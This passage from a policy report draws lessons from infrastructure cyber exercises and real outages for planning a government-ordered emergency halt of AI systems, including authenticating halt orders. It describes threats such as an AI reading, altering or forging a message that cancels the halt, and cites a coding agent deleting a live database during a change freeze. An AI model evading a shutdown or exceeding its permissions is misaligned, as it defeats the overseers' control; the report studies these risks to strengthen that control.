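Starting with the base gives it power six hours sooner, but 60,000 customers wait ten hours longer, a total of 600,000 customer-hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on how long the base's generators can run. If they have fuel for 24 hours, the base loses nothing by waiting. If they have fuel for eight, the base goes without power for two hours if the crew starts there and eight hours if it starts with the town. The utility and the base can exchange these figures before an emergency, and an exercise would quickly show whether they have. A federal emergency order could settle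 the dispute in the government's favour, but the utility would still have only one crew.

Restarting services after an AI halt could cause a similar conflict. A health ministry might want hospitals' AI tools back first, but the cloud company has to restart its login and storage services before any customer's software will run. Officials would do better to say which services they need and by when, and let the engineers work out the order.

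GridEx VII also showed that utilities cannot compel their suppliers to help. A transformer maker can promise a utility priority by contract, but if it has promised the same to twenty utilities, it can't serve them all first. The US government, however, can use the Defense Production Act to require companies to put certain orders ahead of others. A utility would have to persuade an official to use that power on its behalf, preferably while the supplier still had spares.

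### Late decisions and unclear leadership

Utilities in GridEx VIII wanted to know which agency's drone guidance applied to them, and players in Cyber Storm IX were unsure how federal agencies would work together. Real attacks have caused similar confusion. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland?* (Ihme, Boling and colleagues, 2025) examines three of them, beginning with the Russian espionage campaign that spread through software updates from the company SolarWinds.

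CISA issued an emergency directive about the SolarWinds attack on 13 December 2020, and the National Security Council set up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group three days later. But no single official led the response until mid-February, when the new administration gave the job to Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser. The group closed on 19 April. A month later, most federal agencies had still not filed the legally required reports on how the attack had affected them.

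The other two cases were ransomware attacks on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, in 2021 and on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, in 2024. Neither met the threshold for a coordination group, and Ihme and colleagues think this significantly hampered the response. A lower threshold might have helped, but agencies fell behind after SolarWinds even with a coordination group, so a named leader with enough staff to follow up with them would probably have made more difference.

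Colonial is also a rare example of a company deliberately stopping a service that millions of people relied on. It found ransomware in its office systems on 7 May 2021 and took the pipeline offline to protect the equipment that ran it. Drivers along the east coast rushed to buy fuel before the pipeline restarted on 12 May. The company decided to stop, but governments and drivers had to deal with much of the resulting shortage. In an AI halt, the government would give the order, and hospitals and banks would be among those affected, so they would have good reason to want a say in the planning.

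The FBI's new cyber strategy aims to cut the time between detecting a threat and warning the victim from days to hours, and from hours to minutes. Kathy Hsu points out in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) that the victim also has to be able to act on the warning. In her example, a security analyst spots an intruder using a stolen account but does not know who may approve disabling it. Before agreeing, the manager responsible for the service wants to know what will stop working. Faster warnings would do little to shorten that delay. An order to halt an AI system could be delayed in the same way if it reached a hospital at three in the morning.

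### Few partners outside the sector

About 15,000 people from some 250 organisations took part in GridEx VII, but respondents to the follow-up survey had worked with a median of only two outside partners during the exercise.

| Outside partner | Share of respondents who worked with it |
|---|---|
| Their reliability coordinator | 51% |
| A state or province | 44% |
| Water utilities | 7% |

The 51 percent is less alarming given that a small utility that only distributes power to homes normally deals with the company that runs the high-voltage lines, which in turn talks to the reliability coordinator. The water figure is harder to excuse. According to *Cyber Resilience*, Snow's (2024) account for the water sector, the planners had written opportunities to work with water utilities into the scenario, and the E-ISAC had expected more players to take them. Respondents also had trouble coordinating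 with other organisations in their own industry.

These figures describe three days in November 2023, and a utility may know its local waterworks well without having called it during the exercise. But water companies need electricity for their pumps, and many power stations need water for cooling. If the two sectors don't talk even in an exercise scripted to encourage it, a utility seems unlikely to think of calling a bank about an AI supplier they both use.

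Practising every connection between sectors would be impractical, since the 12 infrastructure sectors in Cyber Storm IX form 66 pairs. Organisers could choose the few pairs whose failure would do the most harm, or route messages through the ISACs. The Department of Energy's *Clear Path VIII Outcomes Report* describes an exercise that took the first approach, in which a simulated earthquake in Utah strained the links between energy and other sectors. Such links are easier to rehearse in a regional disaster because the companies involved depend on the same roads and bridges, whereas companies that share an AI supplier may have nothing else in common.

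### Three real disruptions

Three recent disruptions were large enough to test coordination outside an exercise. None of them appears to have begun with an attack.

| Disruption | What failed | Who repaired it | Main government role | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide | CrowdStrike, Microsoft and customers' own IT staff | Passing on advice and warning of scams | About a week for most computers |
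| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | The power grid of mainland Spain and Portugal | Grid operators and power companies | Emergency services and public order | Under 16 hours for the high-voltage grid |
| US air traffic, November 2026 | Telecommunications links and some radar feeds | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Grounding flights and checking for an attack | Several hours |

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash, often every time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed stayed down, and IT staff had to repair many of them by hand. The companies that understood the fault led the response, and governments contributed little. Microsoft worked on the recovery with its cloud rivals Amazon and Google. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days,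 many more than its competitors. It later sued CrowdStrike, which said Delta had turned down its offers of help. An AI halt could also take minutes to begin and days to undo, particularly if customers had to restart systems one at a time.

The Iberian blackout began at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, when rising voltages set off a chain of disconnections that brought down the grid within seconds. Operators in Spain and Portugal used hydroelectric stations to restart parts of it, and Spain also drew power from France and Morocco. Failing phone networks made the work harder, but the Portuguese high-voltage grid was back shortly after midnight and the Spanish one at about four in the morning. Spain's interior ministry took charge of emergency management only in the regions that asked it to.

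The operators coordinated well during the blackout, but they had advantages that people managing an AI halt would lack. They had restoration plans, they knew their counterparts across the border, and everyone wanted the power back. They could also restore power before agreeing on what had caused the blackout. The Spanish government, the grid operator and the power companies were still arguing about responsibility months later. After an AI halt, engineers could not safely restart a system until they understood why it had been dangerous, so a similar dispute would prolong the outage.

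The November 2026 ground stop is the closest of the three to a halt, because the FAA chose to stop flights. On 13 November, a contractor for L3Harris was replacing copper telephone lines with fibre-optic ones at a remote site. According to Ma's *FAA telecom problems that triggered the ground stop were so alarming* (2026), the changeover flooded routers across the air traffic control system with more than 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Some radar feeds failed, and the FAA grounded flights nationwide. Service recovered once the FAA found and disconnected the site where the trouble began. The FAA put the number of cancelled flights at about 12,462, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (2026).

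The problem quickly reached the White House Situation Room, and the FBI director, the director of national intelligence and the Defense Department joined a conference call because they feared a foreign attack. By the next day, officials had concluded that there had been none. A national halt to air travel is obvious at once, while the SolarWinds breach went undetected for months because nothing visibly broke. Halting an AI system would be just as visible as halting air travel, but the danger that justified it might not be, so officials could be slow to order a halt and then have to coordinate it in a hurry.

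Even a federal department can have trouble with a supplier. L3Harris owned the old network. On 14 November the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, still did not know whether the cause was a faulty router or a mistake by the installer. He complained that many contractors "provide really poor service to us".

The ground stop came during a run of disruptions, including a Microsoft email outage, that hit every weekday from 12 to 17 November (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, 2026, *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*). Officials told Congress that routine maintenance and software patching were responsible (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*). Efforts to patch PHP, a programming language that many websites use, took down a classified National Security Agency network (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified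 communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*). The defenders' own precautions have also been the usual cause of downtime in Locked Shields.

Judging by officials' public accounts, each organisation repaired its own system, and the government's joint effort went mainly into establishing whether the failures were connected. Players in the first Cyber Storm had struggled with the same question in 2006. Officials answered it faster this time, at least for the ground stop, but many people doubted them at first. People might be just as suspicious of an announcement that an AI halt was precautionary.

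### What happens to the recommendations

Exercise organisers carry out some recommendations promptly. The E-ISAC introduced new options for small utilities in response to a recommendation from GridEx VII. Earlier reports had also called for more Canadian participation, and SecurityWeek reported that it rose at GridEx VIII.

Recommendations that depend on many organisations have progressed more slowly. After GridEx VI in 2021, participants reported that communications had been "severely strained" and that this could "essentially halt the grid restoration process", according to HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks*. The next two GridEx exercises led to further recommendations on communications.

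Hard scenarios may explain some of this repetition, but not the delay in updating the National Cyber Incident Response Plan. The update was apparently still a draft in November 2026, more than four years after Cyber Storm VIII showed it was needed.

In 2008, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the follow-up to the first Cyber Storm exercise. The Department of Homeland Security had planned 66 activities to address the exercise's lessons. More than two years after the exercise, it had completed most of them, but 16 were still under way, with no completion dates, and 7 were only planned. The department had already held Cyber Storm II when the GAO warned that later exercises might repeat the same lessons.

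This audit is better evidence than the assurances that usually follow an exercise, because the auditors did not work for the organiser and counted individual tasks. It also shows that a good deal of follow-up happened. However, the audit is old and covers only one exercise. In 2020 the GAO found a related weakness at FEMA, which had completed after-action reviews for fewer than a third of the disasters since January 2017.

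Hsu recommends repeating the part of an exercise that went wrong, since people can complete a assigned fix without solving the problem. If players could not find anyone authorised to approve a shutdown, the next exercise should check whether they can. The Department of Energy describes its Clear Path series as a chance to validate improvements in this way. A retest can be as small as one unannounced phone call at night to check whether a cloud company's emergency number reaches someone who can stop a system.

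### Do exercises improve the real response?

Participants in earlier editions of GridEx consistently reported that it had helped them assess and improve their response, according to Security Magazine. A plausible reason is that an official who met a utility's security chief at an exercise knows whom to call and is more likely to get a frank answer. In Cyber Storm IX, state officials preferred CISA staff they already knew, which suggests that such relationships matter, though it doesn't show that exercises created them.

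Research on emergency exercises outside cybersecurity supports part of this view. Skryabina and colleagues reviewed studies of health emergency exercises in 2017 and found that the exercises seemed to improve participants' knowledge and confidence. There was much less evidence about performance in real emergencies, partly because disasters are rare and it would be hard to find a comparable city that had not rehearsed.

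The bombing of the Manchester Arena in England on 22 May 2017, which killed 22 people, provides evidence both for and against the value of exercises. In a later study by Skryabina and colleagues, health workers who had taken part in exercises before the attack tended to feel better prepared for it. But the public inquiry found that in a large exercise a year earlier, the police officer in charge of the first response had too much to do, and communication with the other emergency services broke down. Nobody fixed this properly, and it happened again on the night of the attack. Firefighters did not reach the arena for more than two hours.

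The difference may be whether one person can make the change or several have to agree on it. A paramedic can use a lesson from an exercise on the next shift, but reducing the police officer's workload would have required several managers to agree on new procedures, find staff and test the result. Most of the coordination problems in GridEx and Cyber Storm also require several people to agree on changes.

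Sceptics can also argue that players mainly practise with people they already know. The GridEx VII survey gives this some support, since the median respondent worked with only two outside partners, and about half worked with the reliability coordinator. Even when players form useful new relationships, these may not extend to the people in charge. During the SolarWinds attack, National Guard units in the north-eastern states held their annual Cyber Yankee exercise with the FBI and CISA. The National Security Council did not call on the Guard to respond to the attack itself, probably because officials did not know what it could do or how to request it, according to Ihme and colleagues. They wrote in a US Army War College publication and favour a larger military role, but their example is still fair.

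Exercises probably help individuals respond faster, especially when they later deal with someone they met there. The evidence that exercises fix problems between organisations is weaker, and depends a lot on whether anyone checks afterwards. Relationships are also lost when people change jobs, which is a particular concern at CISA after its workforce cuts. Organisers could measure how much a response relies on personal relationships by telling some players that their usual contact is on leave and timing how long they take to find someone else.

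## Communications when the usual networks fail

Almost everything organisations rehearse in these exercises requires them to reach each other. A serious cyberattack can disable their phones and email, or leave both working while an intruder reads the messages. Out-of-band communications are channels that do not depend on the affected network or systems. A utility might keep satellite phones for a blackout, and a bank might give its security team messaging accounts outside the bank's systems.

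An intruder in a working email system is easy to overlook. During the SolarWinds attack, hackers got into email accounts at the Department of Homeland Security, including the acting secretary's. The Associated Press later reported that senior officials had switched to freshly wiped phones and the messaging app Signal.

### What the exercises found

During GridEx III in 2015, urgent messages on the E-ISAC's web portal were quickly buried under newer ones, according to NERC's *Grid Security Exercise GridEx III Report* (2016). After GridEx IV, NERC told power companies to plan for using several technologies, since landlines, internet calls and mobile phones might not all be available in a large attack. It also recommended a backup radio system for the E-ISAC, according to E&E News' *Grid overseer warns of threats after GridEx*.

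The GridEx VI exercise in 2021 highlighted that phone companies need electricity, and that power companies need communications to restore it in the right order. Brandon Wales, then CISA's executive director, told Utility Dive that utilities had backups, but that there were questions about what help the government could provide and what companies should handle themselves.

More than 60 percent of the recommendations from GridEx V, VI and VII concerned communication, according to the Electric Power Research Institute's *Nationwide Resilient Communications System (NRCS) Kickoff Meeting* (2025). Utilities provide most of the institute's funding. The figure probably overstates the problem of failed networks, because the gaps in those three exercises also included unclear roles and the kinds of information people shared.

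Cyber Storm is a weaker test of communication when networks fail, because most players keep their own phones and email. Still, its players relied on simulated social media in 2022, which is a warning because social media would be full of rumours in a real attack. Among the financial exercises, Quantum Dawn VIII is the most relevant because its scenario included a cut cable. Waking Shark II mainly exposed a lack of coordination.

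### The hotline and the satellite phones

GridEx VII produced the most specific findings. In its scenario, the data links failed, leaving operators with voice communication as a last resort, and then the voice networks failed too.

NERC has a hotline for reliability coordinators, but it had no alternative on different infrastructure, and the scenario disabled its main facility. Utilities and executives had satellite phones but no shared directory of the numbers, so an executive might not have known which number to call.

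NERC promised a better backup for the hotline. The E-ISAC was to work out how to create and maintain a satellite phone directory for the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, and how much it would cost. Daily Energy Insider reported that additional voice and data infrastructure was among the most expensive recommendations. Manny Cancel, the E-ISAC's chief executive, said the recommendations required resources and funding.

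The directory should be the easiest of these to provide, but somebody has to keep it up to date, and people need a copy they can read when their office network is down.

### Progress by GridEx VIII

By January 2025 the E-ISAC had reviewed how the industry's leaders would communicate in a major emergency. It found that the existing procedures did not adequately reflect what they would need, that some people knew the procedures much better than others, and that companies used many different tools. It recommended "PACE" planning, which means choosing four methods in advance:

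- **Primary:** the best method, for normal use.
- **Alternate:** another common method that works less well.
- **Contingency:** a slower or less convenient method that can still do the job.
- **Emergency:** the last resort, which may cause delays.

Meanwhile, EPRI was planning a communications system for the whole North American grid that would not need commercial phone companies and could run for weeks without outside power. One reason was that ordinary satellite phones don't support conference calls on their own. When operators begin restoring a grid, a reliability coordinator wants to speak to all the control centres in its region at once, and calling them one by one would be slow.

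An earlier demonstration linking three main sites had mixed results. Satellite links that bypassed the satellite companies' ground stations worked well, as did equipment that let people on different kinds of phone and radio talk together. High-frequency (HF) radio, which can cover long distances by bouncing signals off the upper atmosphere, connected pairs of sites but failed to connect all three. EPRI attributed this partly to poor training on the radio consoles. Terminals for low-orbit satellites needed a clear view towards the horizon in every direction, which is hard to find in a city.

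The new system was still a long way off when GridEx VIII took place in November 2025. In May 2025, EPRI's *Supplemental Project Notice* was still seeking at least eight organisations to pay $45,000 each for a nine-month first phase, which would produce only a design and could not have finished before the exercise. Eight contributions would total $360,000, less than the $400,000 EPRI estimated for a single permanent station. EPRI has an interest in stressing the need for its project, but its description of the weaknesses largely matches what GridEx found.

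It is less clear how far NERC had got with the hotline and directory. In its report on GridEx VIII, NERC again asked the reliability coordinators and the council to improve how they communicate, so at least the procedures were apparently unfinished.

### Backup channels and what they depend on

Each common backup solves a particular problem and can fail for reasons that its users may not expect.

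| Channel | When it helps | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Priority calling | The phone network is overloaded | An outage of the phone network |
| Satellite phone | Local lines and masts are down | A failed ground station, or being indoors |
| Satellite internet | Local cables are cut | A software fault at the satellite company |
| HF radio | Most other infrastructure is down | Solar storms, or a shortage of trained operators |
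| Separate messaging accounts | An intruder is in the company's email | Loss of the internet, or of the cloud provider that hosts the app |

CISA runs the American priority calling services, one for landlines and one for mobile phones. An approved user dials a code, and the network tries to connect that call ahead of ordinary ones. This helps when millions of people are phoning their families, but not if the network is down.

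Newer channels can also fail everywhere at once. On 24 July 2025 a software failure interrupted the satellite internet service Starlink around the world for about two and a half hours. Three months later, a fault at Amazon Web Services disrupted Signal, which some organisations keep for use when their usual networks fail.

The Rogers outage in Canada shows how many services one fault can stop. On 8 July 2022, Rogers, one of the country's largest telecoms companies, removed a filter from its routers during an upgrade. A flood of routing data then overwhelmed the core of its network, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. More than 12 million customers lost service, many for about a day. The national debit payment system, Interac, also failed. Many customers could not call 911, because their phones still detected Rogers masts and did not switch to a competitor's network.

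Rogers' engineers also lost the network they used to manage the equipment, since it relied on the same core. Emergency SIM cards from rival carriers, a cheap precaution, let some staff keep talking to each other because the cards didn't depend on Rogers' network.

On 4 October 2021, a mistaken maintenance command cut off Facebook's data centres. The company's out-of-band network for repairing such faults also failed, so engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict security slowed them down. An AI company that planned to shut down its models remotely could face the same delay.

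None of these failures required an attacker. NERC (2026) also published a lesson on a loss of telecommunications, which it blamed on a lack of contractor oversight.

### Why a second channel may add little

Suppose a utility has two communication channels, and each fails in 10 percent of emergencies. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in 1 percent of emergencies (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01).

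Suppose two channels that fail independently have a 1 percent chance of both failing in an emergency. Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance of a common cause that takes out both, such as a fault in a network core that they share. In the other 95 percent of emergencies, the channels still have a 1 percent chance of failing together. The total chance of losing all contact is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0595, or about 6 percent, which is about six times the chance without the common cause.

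The utility could buy a third channel that also fails 10 percent of the time, but the benefit would depend on what that channel relied on.

| Channels | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Two, independent | 1% |
| Two, sharing a common cause | About 6% |
| Three, all sharing the common cause | About 5.1% |
| Two sharing the common cause, plus one that is independent | About 0.6% |

An independent third channel reduces the risk by a factor of ten, while one that uses the shared core is hardly worth its price. These figures are invented, and a real utility would struggle to estimate them because common causes of failure are rare and often unknown until they happen. But it can look for shared parts without exact figures.

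Buying lines from different suppliers does not ensure that they use separate infrastructure. On 11 September 2001, some financial firms discovered that lines they had bought from different companies ran through the same Verizon building beside the World Trade Center. NERC's rules already require control centres to have a backup means of communication that uses different infrastructure from their normal one, but EPRI warns that common ways of complying may not be enough. Switching off the main network during an exercise and seeing who can still be reached is a more reliable check than comparing suppliers.

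### Sending an order to halt AI systems

Phones and email might keep working during an emergency AI halt, but the people receiving the order would still need to know it was real. The AI systems being halted might be able to read the message, alter it or imitate the sender.

In June 2025 somebody used AI to copy the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, and contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The impostor used Signal, an encrypted app, so encryption alone does not prove who is calling. A hostile state or a business rival might fake a halt order to damage a company. A dangerous AI system would gain more by faking a message that cancelled the halt.

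A digital signature is probably the best defence for written orders. The official signs the order with a secret key, and each company checks it with a matching public key it received beforehand. If anyone changes a word, the check fails. The order also needs a serial number and an expiry time, or someone could resend an old one. The company should run the check on a simple device that its AI systems cannot reach, since a compromised computer could report a false order as genuine.

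A company that receives an order by telephone can hang up and call back on a number it already holds. This stops a caller who has only copied an official's voice, but not someone who controls the phone system. As a further check, the official and the company could each keep a sealed paper list of single-use codes.

These methods show who sent an order but cannot show that it was justified. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false warning of an incoming missile through the genuine alert system, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. Requiring two officials to approve a halt order would reduce the risk of such a mistake but would add some delay. A cancellation should have the same safeguards as the order.

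Combining written messages with calls can be faster than calling everyone. Suppose a government has to reach 400 companies, and each call takes three minutes, including the security check. Ten callers would need two hours to reach them all. If the government first sent a signed message and 90 percent of the companies confirmed it promptly, the same ten people could call the other 40 in 12 minutes. A named person should confirm each order, because many companies use AI assistants to sort messages and draft replies, and an assistant might acknowledge an order that no employee had seen.

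Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency wanted secure communications, which would be realistic if a halt involved one laboratory. An official could phone or visit five people there before anyone wrote anything down. An order to 400 companies would probably reach the news within minutes, and an AI system with internet access could read it there. For a large halt, it would therefore make more sense to focus on speed and proof of origin than on secrecy.

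A cloud company's PACE plan might start with a signed message to its duty desk, followed by a call to a registered mobile phone, then a satellite phone, and finally a police officer at the door with a paper copy. Planners would have to check that the first three could still work during the halt. Stopping only the AI models should leave the rest of the company's cloud running, but cutting power to whole data centres might also shut down the messaging service that the government was using to reach everyone else.

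## Players who reject the premises of an exercise

An exercise can test how a company checks a halt order only if its staff are willing to imagine receiving one, and some may refuse. Scenario rejection, which exercise staff often call "fighting the scenario", means disputing or ignoring an exercise's premises instead of responding to them. Organisers do something similar when they overrule a move that spoils their plans.

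| Form | Example in an AI halt exercise | What nobody learns |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the event impossible | An engineer insists that a person must have been directing the AI | What the engineer would do if nobody was |
| Assuming a missing resource | A hospital says a staffing agency will send 50 extra clerks by noon | How long the hospital could cope alone |
| Solving an easier problem | An IT team treats the halt as an outage and restores the service | Whether the team would keep the service off |
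| Overruling an unwelcome move | A cloud company refuses the order, and exercise control rules that it obeyed | What the government would do about a refusal |

Flat denial of the premise is easy to notice, but a team that solves an easier problem instead is harder to spot because it can look busy and competent all day.

A player's claim that no minister would order a halt can be a useful answer or a rejection of the premise, depending on the exercise's objective. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) calls a war game healthy if it meets its objectives. A minister who says "never" has given a result if the exercise is meant to find out whether ministers would order a halt. But when the aim is to find out how a hospital copes with a halt, a hospital manager who says that no minister would order one has avoided the question.

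### Pride, blame and bad scenarios

Professional pride is one reason players reject a premise. In *How to Lead Effective Tabletops*, the security firm Black Hills Information Security tells facilitators to challenge a team's assumptions, such as the belief that a firewall makes a web application invulnerable. People who have spent years building a defence may take the scenario as an insult to their work.

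Senior players can do more damage because others defer to them. In *Your boss, players and sponsor* (2012), Downes-Martin, then a professor at the US Naval War College, argues that successful leaders tend to overestimate their control over events and that few are expert game designers. Downes-Martin watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game during play, without being stopped by its director, and seriously damage the results for the sponsor, a serving four-star officer. Downes-Martin runs games and writes from the view that directors should have more authority, but the anecdote shows how one confident player can change an exercise for everyone.

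Players also reject premises because they fear blame. If a scenario begins with a mistake by a player's own department, accepting that premise in front of a regulator can feel like a confession. CoSN (2025), an American association for school technology staff, recommends keeping the discussion confidential and adopting a "no blame" rule, under which the exercise tests processes and not individuals. An AI company's engineers might need stronger assurances, since their employer could worry that anything they admit about its models would be used against it in a lawsuit.

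Sometimes the players object because the scenario is wrong. A facilitator may have only a minute or two to judge this, and little to base the judgment on. Burns notes in *War Gamers' Handbook* that the field has no agreed criteria for deciding whether a game is flawed.

### What organisers tell players, and what else they can do

Organisers usually address this with an instruction to players. Under the heading "Don't fight the scenario", NYC Emergency Management's *Tabletop Exercise Toolkit Participant Guide* tells players to "assume that the exercise scenario is plausible" and to accept events as the organisers present them. It also limits players to using "only existing assets", which rules out the 50 imaginary clerks. The federal template from the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program has similar wording about plausibility.

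An instruction like this saves time, but it cannot make players believe the scenario. A player who has privately dismissed it can still answer every question and soon forget the exercise. The New York guide lets players rate the scenario's plausibility afterwards on a scale from 1 to 5. A low score would be more useful if players also recorded which premise they doubted.

Organisers can deal with many objections before the exercise. Downes-Martin advises directors to meet senior players during the design stage, explain the objectives and adopt their good ideas. Players who won't commit to playing the game as designed should not get the role. The Naval War College's process also includes two rounds of testing and a rehearsal, which give organisers several chances to find mistakes while they are still easy to fix.

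During play, the facilitator can state an assumption openly and ask players to answer on that basis. CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) expects facilitators to be able to manage "strong personalities", but players accept a ruling more easily from someone who knows the subject. The *Rolls & Responders Game Manual*, written for a tabletop kit from New Zealand's cyber agency, NCSC, suggests having experts available to explain unfamiliar parts of the scenario. If a senior player still insists on changing the game, Downes-Martin would stop it, consult the sponsor, and record any change and its likely effect on the results.

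Black Hills suggests inventing a company, because people are less attached to the outcome when the failing network is not their own. This probably does keep players calmer, but a utility that plays as an invented company can't find out whether its own plan works.

Organisers can also make objections part of the exercise by letting players investigate them. If an engineer doubts that an AI acted alone, exercise control can supply the server logs that a real investigator would request, after a realistic delay. The order stands in the meantime, so the engineer has to decide whether to obey it before seeing the evidence. This takes more preparation than an instruction to accept the premise, because somebody has to write convincing logs.

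### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over organisers overruling a player comes from Millennium Challenge, a $250 million American military experiment that ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002. It combined live and simulated forces and involved more than 13,500 personnel. Blue, an American task force, tested new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, the enemy.

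Van Riper expected an attack, so he struck first. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group in Washington, Red used commercial ships and other unconventional means to defeat a simulated naval battle group in ten minutes. A retired naval officer who assessed the damage counted major warships and four amphibious ships among the losses, but exercise control ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships.

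Van Riper set out this and other complaints in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon released in part in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it. In the report, he estimated how much each limit on Red would distort the assessment of Blue's new methods.

| Limit on Red | Organisers' reason | Effect, according to Van Riper |
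|---|---|---|
| No major attacks at night unless Blue acted first | Too few staff to run the simulation around the clock | Significant |
| From 29 July, orders to Red's forces that bypassed Van Riper | The simulated battle had to match the scheduled live landings | Very significant |
| No chemical weapons | Out of character for Red's commander, and later a problem of secrecy | Significant |
| A scripted surrender on two of four disputed islands | Blue could not gather enough force to take all four | Moderate alone, very significant with the other scripting |

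Some of the orders required Red to leave its air-defence radars on so that Blue could find and destroy them. Van Riper concluded that Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy. The report rates some limits as minor, including the pro-Blue slant of the simulated news, and this makes the more serious complaints easier to believe.

General William Kernan, who headed the organising command, replied at a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Kernan said that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. In a war, the troops would have waited for chemicals to clear, but they could not wait for the simulated ones because the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. Kernan regretted promising "free play", but firmly denied that the organisers had fixed the result in advance.

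Kernan also explained the loss of the fleet. The real ships had to use training lanes close to shore, and the computer moved the simulated ships to match. The organisers had switched off some of the simulated ships' defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic. The Navy complained that it would never fight that way.

This is a fair objection to the scale of Red's victory, though it is hard to say how much difference these problems made. The damage assessor checked one related fault, which had prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, and correcting for it saved one ship. That correction did not cover the fleet's position or the other missing defences.

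Restoring the fleet was reasonable, since the alternative was to waste thousands of people's training time. Using the later battles as evidence is much harder to defend, because beating an enemy that controllers tell when to switch on its radars is poor evidence that a method works. Kernan put forward only two of the four main concepts for adoption, which counts somewhat against the charge that the organisers had decided everything beforehand. Yet in its final report, U.S. Joint Forces Command called the experiment its "most extensive and realistic assessment" of the concepts so far.

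The organisers of an AI halt exercise could face the same temptation. A cloud company might refuse the halt order in the morning, when the afternoon session is about restarting its systems. Exercise control could record the refusal, give officials an hour to respond, and then announce that the exercise will continue as if the company had obeyed. The afternoon would still be good practice, but the report should not say that the company complied.

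### When the objectors are right

The Navy's complaint shows why organisers should listen to people who reject a scenario. Kernan admitted that nobody had noticed the problem with the ships' position until Red was about to attack. A naval officer who had seen the plan a month earlier might have spotted it.

Forbidding objections can also produce false confidence. Suppose that in an exercise's script, halting a utility's AI tools stops its operators from controlling circuit breakers. An engineer points out that the breakers don't use AI, and the facilitator replies that players must not fight the scenario. The team then solves the scripted problem, and the utility's managers read that the utility can survive an AI halt, even though nobody has examined the poor demand forecasts that a halt might really cause.

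The engineer's objection is useful because it is about a specific mechanism, which someone can check. A facilitator cannot check "That would never happen", so the best reply is to ask what the player would expect to see if it did happen. Judging objections by whether they can be checked is imperfect, since an expert may sense that something is wrong before being able to explain it, but it is fairer than treating every doubt as bad behaviour.

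The big infrastructure exercises have no publicly documented dispute on the scale of Millennium Challenge. The closest example is a mild disagreement in Cyber Storm IX over the severity of the fictional attack. CISA published the disagreement, which is about the best an organiser can hope for, although publishing it was easy because both severity ratings led to the same action.

### Which AI premises players could accept

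An AI halt scenario requires players to accept several unfamiliar premises at once, and their doubts about each one compound. Suppose a grid manager thinks each of four premises is 70 percent likely, given the ones before it. The manager would then give the whole story a 24 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If evidence raised two of the premises to 95 percent, the figure would rise to 44 percent. An exercise doesn't need a likely scenario, but these invented numbers suggest why removing an unnecessary premise can help as much as defending it.

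Smith and colleagues kept the other premises of RAND's Robot Insurgency familiar, setting it only 12 to 18 months ahead and telling players to assume that technology and world politics had otherwise changed little. An expert briefed the players and answered their questions. The designers acknowledged that it is unclear how people might lose control of an AI, but argued that the possible harm was large enough to justify studying the risk anyway.

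Withholding the attacker's identity until the second turn also lets sceptics take part without first agreeing that an AI could act alone. But players can then spend the first hour on a more familiar problem, such as a Chinese attack.

RAND sought players who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, so its experience is a weak guide to how a more sceptical group would react. Grid operators, for example, might dismiss the scenario much more readily. Some doubts are reasonable, such as the RAND players' doubt that a wide shutdown was feasible, and organisers should let players raise them.

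For more ordinary threats, organisers can point to real cases. CISA (2024) includes case studies in its tabletop package for defence suppliers and bases part of the opening on a genuine warning about Russian hackers. Organisers can now support some premises of an AI halt in a similar way.

| Premise | Precedent | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| An AI can break into a hardened network without human help | Two OpenAI models did so in a British government test in 2026 | That it would do so unprompted, against active defenders |
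| An AI agent can act against its user's instructions | In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes | That the harm would spread beyond one customer |
| A government can get an AI service switched off | In 2023, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks after an order from the privacy regulator | That an order would work within hours and cover many companies |
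| Officials will stop an essential service as a precaution | The Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide on 13 November 2026, after some radar feeds failed | That they would do so when nothing had visibly failed |

None of these cases comes close to uncontrolled agents taking over factories around the world, so organisers who want that scenario should present it as an assumption. A milder scenario could stay closer to the evidence. For example, a company might give an agent a routine task, only for the agent to break into the networks of two suppliers. Players could still argue about whether this justified a halt.

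When players say that nobody would order a halt, the response should depend on their role. Ministers should be free to refuse to order one, and the exercise can then explore what follows. Operators can start after the order has arrived. A lawyer who objects that the official had no power to issue the order may well be right under current American law. Organisers could spend an hour on that question with the right officials present, then tell players to assume for the rest of the exercise that an emergency law has granted the power.

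## What outsiders can learn from restricted exercise reports

Outsiders learn about these exercises mainly from the organisers, who decide what to publish and usually want their exercise to look worthwhile. A bank that wants to learn from a power-grid exercise and a legislator who wonders whether the government could carry out an AI halt both have to rely on what the organisers release.

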